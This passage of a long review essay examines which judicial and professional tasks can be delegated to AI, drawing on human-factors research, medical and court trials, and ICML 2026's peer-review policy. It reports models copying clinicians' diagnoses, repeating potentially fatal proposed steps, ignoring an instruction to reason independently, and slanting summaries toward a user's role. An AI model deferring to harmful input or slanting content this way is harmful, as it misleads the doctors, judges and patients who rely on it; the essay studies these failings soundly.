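The objection doesn't rule out every summary. Hill points out that a short summary can preserve important doubts and dependencies that a long report can bury. A court could therefore require summaries to list every condition an expert attached to a conclusion, with page references. The tool would still have to identify which conditions are important, and in an unusual case that may require the judgement the court meant to reserve.

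It can also be hard to tell what a summary has changed. The trial judgments in the war-crimes experiment averaged about 164,000 words, too many for GPT-4o to read alongside the other documents, so the researchers had it use its own summaries of them. Some newer models that read the full text did respond to the defendant's character, and Posner and Saran suggest that summarising had probably removed the subtle cues. This is doubtful because, by their own description, the cues were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

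### Permitting what is cheaper to check than to do

One argument is that AI help should be permitted for work that takes much longer to do than to check. A judge can confirm in a minute that a precedent exists, or compare a polished paragraph with the original. An AI-generated list of dates is also easy to check if each entry links to a page. This principle adapts well to new tools because it depends on how much effort it takes to find a mistake rather than on a guess about what AI can do.

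Having a person judge AI output works badly for omissions, which the person can find only by redoing the work. Bainbridge described a more general difficulty in industrial control rooms. Companies installed computers because the computers could make certain decisions better than operators, then asked the operators to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because an operator who could not match the computer's speed or take in as much information could only judge whether its decisions seemed acceptable.

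Human attention is also limited. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a judge who has to tick a box to confirm having checked a summary could easily get into the habit of ticking it without checking.

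Checking can also cancel out the benefit of help. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that as code becomes easier to produce, people will have more machine-made work to review and test. Any estimate of the effort of checking therefore has to include checks made after many others have found nothing wrong.

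### Reserving acts that need a person

Some acts may need a person no matter how well a machine performs them. A homeowner who loses the roof case can read the judge's reasons, appeal against them, and complain about the judge's conduct. Wood and Rebera want people to keep a prominent role partly because people, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility. Posner and Saran argue that the public can influence who becomes a judge, and may refuse to accept judgment by a machine it has no such influence over. On this view, judges should work out and give their reasons themselves because they have to answer for them.

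In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered several possible grounds for a general right to a human decision, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons. Huq concluded that none of them justified such a right, and argued that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, enforceable in court, would usually better address problems of due process, privacy and discrimination.

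The war-crimes experiment supports some of this scepticism. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their explanations, although it seems to have influenced them as a group, and three of the 31 gave reasons that supported the opposite of what they decided. A model's explanations aren't necessarily more revealing. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, someone who weighs consequences as well as formal rules, it upheld the same conviction and added a policy argument. Written reasons are still useful even when they don't describe what influenced the judge, because an appeal court can test whether they justify the result.

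Ben Green raised a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Human oversight can then make a flawed tool look legitimate, while agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that any proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm.

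Green's argument is strongest against rules that let a tool propose an outcome and a person approve it. Reserving a task for a person means they must do the work, not just approve it. This difference shrinks, however, if most of what the judge knows about the evidence comes from an AI summary. A court that relies on this principle should therefore ask whether the judge could defend the finding about the leak from the documents themselves. If the judge could only repeat the summary, the homeowner would gain very little from having a human decide.

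### Reserving the work that keeps people skilled

Bainbridge made the classic argument for keeping people in practice. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine do the work may become inexperienced again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work takes more skill than normal.

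Bainbridge argued that people also need to use knowledge often to recall it efficiently, and that they develop it only by acting and seeing the results. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and there was concern that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Judges appointed after AI summaries arrive could lack such skills too. Professions that automated earlier provide evidence on how much skill people lose.

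This principle can reverse the usual view of which tasks are safe to hand over. Reading a whole file may keep a judge in practice, and it also gives them a feel for the case. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived in the control room up to half an hour early to get a feel for the plant. People also remember information better when they have to work out what it means, so Bainbridge wondered whether a display that was too easy to understand might leave operators knowing less about the process. A very clear summary could likewise leave a judge knowing less about the case.

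Unaided practice can burden people other than the professional. If judges read every file without AI to maintain their skills, the parties wait longer for a decision. An institution can also preserve a skill without prohibiting AI in every case. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. Judges could similarly read some of their files without AI or work on practice cases, although practice cases would not prepare them for kinds of error nobody had anticipated. The argument about preserving skill therefore supports regular unaided work more clearly than it supports a permanent ban on AI.

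### Reserving what is grave or irreversible

Wood and Rebera use the example of lethal force to show why the consequences of a mistake matter. Suppose a security system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who has to decide what happens next can look at the video and see the mistake, but if the system controls a weapon that fires by itself, the person may be dead before anyone can intervene. Even a correct identification may not be enough to justify an attack, because a soldier who is allowed to attack an enemy combatant may have moral reasons not to.

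Serious decisions and irreversible ones call for somewhat different rules. When a mistake cannot be undone, an institution needs a delay or an independent check before anyone acts, and AI could provide that check as a second reader. When a decision is serious, the institution also has more reason to want the most accurate help available, so seriousness alone cannot justify excluding AI. It could even justify requiring a tool that reliably catches mistakes.

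The principle is also hard to apply to separate tasks. Even a chronology can do serious harm if a judge relies on it to remove a child from a parent. Gravity therefore often works better for limiting AI use in certain types of case than for dividing the tasks within a case. Mistakes in small cases can also be hard to correct. If an appeal would cost more than the invoice, the builder may never get a judge's mistake about the storm corrected.

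### What prohibition costs

Prohibiting AI help with a task can also do harm. If a tool finds tumours that radiologists miss, a hospital that bans it leaves some patients undiagnosed. A public agency that makes its staff summarise every file by hand has to pay for those hours or make people wait. These losses are easy to overlook because the people affected rarely learn that a better decision was available.

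Bail decisions are the clearest example in law. New York law required judges to decide bail based on the risk that a defendant would flee. As Posner and Saran report, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) built a machine-learning model that predicted this risk better than judges did, using information such as criminal records and charges. They estimated that replacing judges with the model could cut the share of defendants jailed by 41.9% without increasing crime. If that estimate is right, reserving the prediction for judges puts many defendants in jail unnecessarily.

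The model was not an LLM, and the outcomes of bail decisions are unusually easy to measure. Posner and Saran point out that few important legal disputes depend on a single quantity, and most US states require judges to weigh several factors when setting bail. They also note that many New York judges considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime, factors the statute had excluded. In the roof case, no later event will show whether the judge was right about when the leak began. The bail study therefore strongly supports using predictions where the law requires a prediction, but gives much weaker support for letting AI decide whom to believe.

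### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how the benefits and harms of AI summaries can be compared. Suppose a court has 1,000 files. An AI summary saves a judge 20 minutes on each file, but 2% of the summaries, or 20 in total, leave out a material fact.

Suppose that judges check every summary carefully, which takes 15 minutes each and catches 60% of the omissions. The court saves five minutes per file, or about 83 hours in total, and eight omissions remain. If the judges only skim, which in this example takes no extra time and catches 10%, the court saves about 333 hours and 18 omissions remain.

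| How judges check | Net time saved per file | Total time saved | Omissions caught | Omissions remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully | 5 minutes | 83 hours | 12 | 8 |
| By skimming | 20 minutes | 333 hours | 2 | 18 |

Careful checking takes an extra 250 hours and catches ten more omissions. Spending 25 hours to find each one may seem excessive for unpaid invoices but reasonable for custody cases. Skimming saves the judge time, but the person whose evidence went missing bears the loss. If judges skimmed half the files despite a rule requiring careful checks, the court would save about 208 hours and 13 omissions would remain, five more than if they had followed the rule.

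The example does not yet show whether AI makes decisions worse, because judges also miss things when they read files themselves. If they overlook a material fact in 1% of files, they make ten omissions without AI. Careful use of summaries would then reduce both reading time and omissions, while skimming would nearly double the omissions. If judges overlook something in 3% of files, even skimming would reduce omissions. A court cannot tell which of these situations it is in if it measures only the tool's mistakes.

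### Applying the principles to summaries

The six principles lead to different rules on summaries, and several depend on facts that a court would have to measure:

| Principle | Rule for summaries | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Give each task to whoever does it better | Permit them if judges using summaries miss fewer material facts than judges reading alone | A new model, or a change in how carefully judges check |
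| Reserve the decision but not the preparation | Permit them as preparation | Evidence that summaries change judges' findings |
| Permit what is cheaper to check than to do | Permit narrow requests with page references, but not general summaries that need a full reading to check | A cheap and reliable way to find omissions |
| Reserve acts that need a person | Permit them as a guide to the file if the judge can defend each finding from the original documents | Judges relying on the summary alone |
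| Reserve the work that keeps people skilled | Require judges, especially new ones, to read some files without a summary | Evidence that other training preserves the skill |
| Reserve what is grave or irreversible | Permit them in small disputes, and in grave cases only after the judge has read the file | An appeal or second reader that reliably catches mistakes |

A court can combine these rules. In the invented example, it could have judges read 100 of the 1,000 files without AI. With AI and careful checking on the rest, the court would save about 75 hours instead of 83. The judges would stay in practice, and if colleagues reread those 100 files, the court could begin to estimate how often its judges miss a material fact on their own.

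## Controlled experiments on automation and on earlier help

A court that lets AI prepare but not make decisions assumes that help with analysis harms human judgement less than help with choosing. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested a similar assumption by giving people different amounts of automation in simulated cockpits and control rooms.

### From analysis to decision

In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 of these experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. For example, one display might only diagnose a fault, while another might also recommend the repair.

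The experiments used different measures, from reaction times to error rates, so Onnasch's team converted the results to ranks. The team ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with work done by hand lowest. It then ranked the same conditions by people's performance, treating two as tied unless the difference was statistically significant.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two such rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of conditions in which people performed better with more automation, minus the number in which they performed worse, divided by the total number of pairs. An experiment with three conditions has three pairs. If performance improves at every step, tau is 3/3, or 1. If performance is worse with more automation in one pair and better in the other two, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about .33. If performance worsens at every step, tau is −1. Ties need a small correction. Tau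 uses only the order of the results, so a value of .5 does not mean that performance improved by half.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 |
| Performance when people had to take over | 9 | −.337 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −.294 |
| Workload as people perceived it | 12 | −.242 |

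With more automation, performance was generally better while the automation worked but worse once it failed and people had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. People also tended to be less aware of what the system was doing when more was automated.

The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, with an average tau of .68 for routine performance and −.90 for taking over. Onnasch's team suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and recommended giving them some part in decisions wherever they may have to take over. This is the best experimental support for letting AI prepare decisions but not make them.

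However, the figure of −.90 is fragile because it appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both co-authored by members of Onnasch's team. The team also found no degree of automation below which people got the benefits without any drawbacks, so help with analysis carries some risk too.

The results are also hard to apply to a court. In the takeover tests, the automation stopped completely. A judge whose summarising tool crashes can read the file, so a wrong summary is more dangerous than a missing one. The findings on awareness are more relevant, because some of those experiments counted how often people followed wrong advice. But the experiments compared help with analysis against help with action, whereas the two tasks separated in the roof case are both mainly analysis.

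### Whether the effect holds for professionals

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. In one of the four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Airline pilots performed better with more automation, while for air traffic controllers tau was zero on every measure. Of the four experiments, only the one with controllers seems to have tested what happened when people had to take over from the automation.

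Jamieson and Skraaning added early results from their own experiment, in which licensed operators worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. More automation made no difference to the operators' performance or workload, and it improved their awareness. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack effect might predict performance on simple laboratory tasks, but that there was little evidence for it in complex work. They also pointed to several airlines that had started with a rigid ranking of automation levels and later let pilots combine features to suit the situation.

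They published the full control-room study in 2019. In 2020 Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself fails. The operators in the study had software that guided them through test procedures, with varying amounts of automation, and it kept working when a valve in the simulated plant failed.

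Wickens and colleagues also objected that the awareness test asked operators which readings were important, but not what those readings currently were. They said the study did not measure routine performance, so performance after a failure could not be compared with it, and that with eight crews in each condition the study could easily have missed a real difference. They added that the operators' own ratings of how far they had lost touch with the process did fit the lumberjack effect, but the 2019 study had given those ratings little weight.

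These are good reasons not to treat the control-room study as a refutation, but it is still informative for courts. Judges will often use a working tool on a file that has something wrong with it, and operators in the comparable situation did no worse with more automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how well the lumberjack effect applies to real workplaces. Experiments on students therefore give reasonable support for the line between analysis and decision, but experiments on professionals give very little.

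### Summaries and highlights

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, came close to testing for spillover. They gave 206 law students legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Some students also got a one-sentence AI summary, some got AI highlighting in the text, some got both, and some got neither. The students had to find particular passages and judge the complaint's quality.

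Highlighting cut the time students took by 30% without lowering the quality of their work on any measure. The summary affected neither speed nor quality. Students who had both were faster than those with no help, but slower than those with highlighting alone.

This is mildly reassuring about spillover. But the students had the complaint in front of them, and a page can replace a twenty-page surveyor's report much more easily than a single sentence can replace a document. A judge who reads only the summary runs a greater risk than these students did.

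Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues, in which two trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. When the words that had most influenced the model were highlighted, the employees took 83 seconds per complaint instead of 148 and said they trusted the summaries more. The highlighting could have made mistakes easier to find, but automation bias would also produce these results.

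Two studies from 2025 examined the summaries themselves. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two LLMs summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The models summarised each decision four times: once with no assigned role, once as a judge, and twice as people on opposite sides of the case, such as a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The instructions required some balance; for example, the prosecutor had to consider evidence on both sides, and the defence lawyer had to anticipate counterarguments.

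The summaries still tended to favour the assigned role. In a preliminary test, another model compared some of them with a neutral summary from a law blog and scored the bias in their omissions from 0 (none) to 10 (high). Summaries written for a judge averaged about 6.5, and those for defence lawyers and lawyers in private disputes averaged about 7. The gap is small, and it is unsurprising because the instructions told the model to support the lawyer's client. Cho and colleagues worry more about models that infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant a summary without being asked.

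Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, studied four models' ordinary summaries of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. About 22% of the summaries had a different tone from the original. Most of these changes were to or from a neutral tone, and summaries rarely switched between positive and negative. About 6% of the summaries resembled the beginning of the text noticeably more than the middle. The models were small or old even then, including GPT-3.5 and a three-billion-parameter Llama, so newer models may do better.

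Both teams measured these shifts in the text but did not measure their effect on readers' decisions. Alessa and colleagues explicitly assume that a change of framing affects the reader. This is plausible, but a judge who also reads the surveyor's report may ignore a summary that makes the report sound harsher than it is.

### Suggested answers

There is much stronger evidence that a tool influences people when it suggests the answer itself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

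When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Other experiments in medicine had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the level achieved without help. Correct advice reportedly made a correct decision ten times more likely, but that figure probably refers to the odds, since people who are already right more than a tenth of the time cannot become ten times as likely to be right. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which doctors also showed automation bias towards an LLM.

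Explanations may not stop biased AI recommendations from misleading clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests AI second opinions in medicine, reports that Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the system showed a visual explanation.

These experiments deliberately include many mistakes, so they show how easily bad advice misleads people, not whether a tool does more harm than good. In most of them the AI also helped with the judgement itself, which a task-level boundary would prohibit. They become relevant to permitted tasks when a tool does more than it was asked to do. A judge who asks for a summary and also gets a view on who should win is in much the same position as Dratsch's radiologists.

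### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

One possible defence is for professionals to reach their own view first, as Quebec's optional checklist advises judges to do. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this order with 70 US doctors, who worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Of these, 27 could use a customised GPT-4 from the start. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response and could revise their answers.

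Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave the AI-first doctors an average of 85% and the AI-second doctors 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Before seeing the AI's response, the AI-second group had averaged 75%. The AI alone scored 87%. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly.

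This is evidence against assuming that people make better decisions if they go first. The AI-second doctors may have held on to their own mistakes. The AI's response raised their scores for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but lowered them in 12. Some of the improvement may also have come from a second attempt at the case.

The researchers in the trial had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it did not reliably do so, and it often repeated diagnoses that doctors in the second group had already given. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them. When it had not seen them, its list contained all three diagnoses from a doctor on the same case only 3% of the time.

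In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how an expert's list of possible diagnoses affects the list a model gives. They ran simulations with 61 published medical cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Seeing an expert list that included the right diagnosis made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it too, partly because they copied from the list. When the expert list left out the right diagnosis, the models became 5.4 points less likely to include it on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

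GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the proposed next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. Lopez and colleagues found that running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average for potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also helped. No patient or doctor acted on any of these answers, so the study measured only how the models responded.

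Making a judgment before seeing the AI's does not stop people from moving towards the AI's answer either. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's evidence, while three other specialists and three trainees saw it as they worked. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in both groups, but the doctors who made a diagnosis first ended up agreeing with the AI more closely. The order may not explain this difference, because the study had so few doctors and only one group included trainees.

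For a court, the main advantage of having the judge go first may be the record it creates. If the judge writes that the leak began in March, then changes this to May after reading the AI's assessment, a colleague can ask why. The medical trials also suggest that a judge who uses AI as a second reader should leave their own view out of the request.

### Trials in working hospitals and courts

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested early help in a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two busy hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the patients spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and history, then wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist received only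 their age and sex.

Specialists read the chatbot's report for about 15 seconds. Their consultations with patients who had used the chatbot alone averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes in the control group, a reduction of 28.7%. Patients also found communication easier.

Tao and colleagues looked for signs that the reports had changed doctors' decisions. They trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had seen a report from notes by those who hadn't, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences between the two groups' notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They took this as compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the AI's suggestions.

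That conclusion is too strong. More than a quarter of the notes compared with the chatbot's reports were blank in the relevant section, and brief notes can look alike even when the reasoning behind them differs. Of the 72 doctors who found the tool useful for decisions, 63 named its suggested diagnoses as one of its most valuable features, so the suggestions probably affected their thinking. The trial gives good evidence that early help saves time in a crowded clinic, but it didn't test whether the diagnoses were correct.

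The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law. The control group took the same course without JudgeGPT.

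Districts with more judges in the specific-training group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the researchers found no decline in the quality of judges' writing. But appeals are a weak measure of how well judges assessed evidence, because a losing party may not have the money to appeal.

The specific training quadrupled use of the tool. It also led judges to make more requests to improve or summarise text and fewer open-ended legal queries, whose answers take longer to check. According to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), about a fifth of the prompts asked the tool for the best decision, or for legal reasoning or an opinion with little input from the judge. Training reduced the share of such requests. Because judges used the tool for both early and late steps, the trial cannot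 separate the effects of early help from those of late help.

Older research on risk scores shows that judges can also ignore advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, while other studies found frequent overrides. A judge who followed a recommendation may have made the same decision without it. Nielsen and colleagues report that in early results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, risk scores had little effect on judges' decisions.

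Overriding a tool does not necessarily show good judgement. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study of Virginia's courts in which judges departed from the risk scores by being more lenient to young defendants and less lenient to black defendants. However, *Man and machine* also describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm, perhaps because they used relevant information it lacked.

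### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A court can also use AI much closer to the decision. When someone sues over a debt and the defendant never responds, the court can issue a default judgment without a trial, but it still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in 6% of debt collection cases, so there is usually nobody to point out a mistake.

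The Los Angeles court sends staff up to 30,000 requests for these judgments each year. Its research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, in files that average 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy unpaid debts:

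- 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed after the legal deadline;
- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded;
- 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment.

Three trained law students reviewed each case, taking an average of 14 minutes, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. The students sometimes disagreed, particularly about whether the evidence supported the balance of the debt, so some of the errors are debatable. But the court had clearly missed some serious errors. In a random sample of requests, six had major defects, yet the court had rejected none of the sample on the grounds that the researchers examined.

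The researchers then built an assistant that uses GPT-4.1 to check seven requirements. For each part of a requirement, the software finds the most relevant pages, extracts passages from them, and confirms that those passages appear in the file. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that links to the passages. The reviewer makes the final choice.

The court in the roof case would prohibit this, because deciding whether a document proves a debt is part of assessing the evidence, and an unmet requirement can decide the case. The experiment therefore tested help with a task that many courts would call reserved.

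Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes with a research attorney from the court. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant, and had up to ten minutes per case. Both groups used the same checklist. Average accuracy per requirement was about 88% without the assistant and 94% with it, a relative improvement of 6.0% that roughly halved the number of errors. Students with the assistant were also 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement.

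The benefits varied by requirement ("n.s." means that the difference was not statistically significant):

| Requirement | Accuracy without the assistant | Accuracy with it | Reduction in errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and legal deadline | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
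| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 44% (n.s.) | 18% (n.s.) |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 60% (n.s.) | 7% (n.s.) |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 57% (n.s.) | 30% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 91% | 5% (n.s.) | 24% |

The assistant helped most where students had to search many pages for a specific fact. This fits the principle of permitting AI help on tasks that take less effort to check than to do.

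The gains look smaller for the defects that mattered most. In reviews of cases with a major defect, students without the assistant correctly rejected the case in 8 of 11, and students with it did so in 9 of 11. The improvement was clearer for inconsistent amounts, which students caught in 11 of 18 reviews without the assistant and 17 of 18 with it. Much of the overall gain came from a drop in false alarms, which also matter because they delay valid claims.

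Students sometimes relied on the assistant too much. On most requirements, they accepted its wrong recommendation in a few cases that unaided students had got right. But students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and it helped them avoid more errors than it caused. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, but not significantly so in statistical terms. Replacing defendants' names with names associated with different races and genders hardly changed the assistant's accuracy.

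This is strong evidence against a blanket ban on AI help with decisions. But the requirements had fairly clear answers in the documents, and the assistant cited its evidence. The homeowner's account of the first leak is different, because no passage in the file settles whether to believe it.

With ten minutes and a checklist, the unaided students rejected most of the cases with major defects, which the court had let through. This suggests that the court might gain a good deal by giving its staff a checklist and more time, even without AI.

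### Time pressure

Time pressure could make help more valuable and mistakes harder to catch. None of the trials described here randomly gave some people less time than others, so they cannot show which effect is stronger. Tao's specialists worked in crowded clinics, but all of them were under pressure, so there was no group with more time to compare them with.

The Los Angeles students had more than twice as long per case as the court's staff. Worledge and colleagues expect that unaided reviewers would miss more defects with less time, so the assistant's advantage in catching them might grow. The time savings might shrink, because people would use all the time they had with or without the assistant. Reviewers in a hurry might also stop opening the cited pages. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and a shorter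 deadline makes checking harder.

A court could test this by giving reviewers either four or ten minutes, with or without the tool, and planting the same errors in each condition. If accuracy with the tool fell sharply at four minutes, a rule that relies on careful checking would be unsafe at the court's current workload.

### The effects of repeated use

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours, whereas a judge may use a summarising tool for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 accounted for how people change with repeated use. People might learn when to trust a tool, but they might also stop checking it or start ignoring its warnings.

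Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial could measure. The immediate effect is the change when someone uses the tool for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between a regular user and a first-time user when both have the tool. Their sum is the global effect, the difference between always having the tool and never having it. The skilling effect is the difference between a regular user who has just lost the tool and someone who never had it, so a negative value is a sign of deskilling.

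Suppose that judges who have never used AI notice 90% of the material facts in a file. Judges using AI summaries for the first time notice 95%, and those who have used them for a year notice 92%. When the court takes the summaries away, the regular users notice only 86%. In this invented example, the immediate effect is +5 points, the habituation effect is −3, the global effect is +2 and the skilling effect is −4. An experiment lasting one afternoon would measure only the immediate effect.

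Running the trial for longer isn't enough if researchers assign the tool by case. If each judge had summaries for a random half of their files, judges who had come to rely on summaries would also be handling the files without them. After a year, the researchers might compare 92% with summaries to 86% without and conclude that summaries helped by six points, three times the true global effect. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving the tool to some people throughout, withholding it from others throughout, and having the rest start or stop at different times.

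Some older evidence suggests that a tool's effects change over time. A 2018 study by Stevenson, cited by Nielsen and colleagues, found that risk assessments gradually influenced judges less, probably because judges returned to their old habits. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which could show whether its staff come to rely on the assistant too much or stop using it.

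Most of the experiments gave people a tool and measured the result. Few tested what professionals do when a rule permits the tool for one task and prohibits it for the next, which is what a court needs to know. A 2026 trial with peer reviewers at ICML came closer to testing this.

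## A randomised trial of a boundary in live use: peer review at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest in its field. Researchers submit full papers for review by other researchers, and an accepted paper often carries as much prestige as a journal article. For the July 2026 conference, the organisers wrote two rules on LLM use and randomly assigned some of the papers and reviewers to one or the other. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report the results of this trial and of an anonymous follow-up survey in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Their team included all four of the conference's program chairs, who had helped design the rules.

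### How ICML reviews papers

ICML received 24,661 papers in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and had 17,886 reviewers. Most papers got about four reviews. A reviewer summarises the paper, sets out its strengths and weaknesses, asks the authors questions, and gives it a score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. An area chair oversees the reviewing of a group of papers. After the authors reply, the area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision on each paper.

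Each paper submitted to ICML must have a qualified author nominated as a "reciprocal reviewer", so not all reviewers are volunteers. If reviewers fail in their duties, the conference can desk-reject all their own papers, which means rejecting them without further consideration.

### The two policies

The strict policy, which ICML calls "conservative", prohibits LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through web search or spelling and grammar checkers.

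The permissive policy sets a task-level boundary. Reviewers may use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish their own text. They may not ask it to assess the paper's quality, identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest points or questions, or outline or write the review. They may give the paper only to an LLM service that doesn't train on their data and limits how long it keeps that data.

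Summaries are also prohibited, but ICML mentions this only in a list of examples at the end of the policy. A reviewer who read the main text could easily assume that a summary counts as permitted help with understanding the paper. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explained in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that summarising conflicts with the goal of keeping human assessment central. ICML is stricter here than the courts that let judges use AI summaries. But the distinction is hard to maintain, because a reviewer who asks enough permitted questions about a paper ends up with something close to a summary.

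The policy also suggests an order of work. The reviewer first reads the paper, asking the LLM about the mathematics and related research. Then, without the LLM, the reviewer writes the summary, the strengths and weaknesses, an overall judgement with three main reasons, and the questions for the authors. Finally, the reviewer uses the LLM to polish the text.

The organisers set this boundary partly on principle and partly to meet demand. They surveyed two groups of past reviewers in November 2025 and got 150 and 74 replies. About 70% of respondents said they were likely to use LLMs for polishing, and about 40% said a ban on writing help would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues had hesitated to allow polishing because some detection tools can no longer identify violations once a conference permits it.

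### Two randomised comparisons

Authors could require the strict policy for their paper, and they did so for 7,041 papers in the main track. The other 16,877 papers could go to reviewers under either policy. Among the reviewers who stated a preference, 16% chose the strict policy, 34% chose the permissive one and 50% accepted either. Each reviewer followed a single policy for all the papers they reviewed.

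In the paper comparison, the organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed LLM use, randomly moved 1,686 of them to the strict policy, and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy. Only strict-policy reviewers handled the moved papers, but some also reviewed papers under the permissive policy. The conference's totals suggest that permissive-policy reviewers wrote only about 60% of the reviews of the permissive-policy papers, which weakens the contrast between the two groups.

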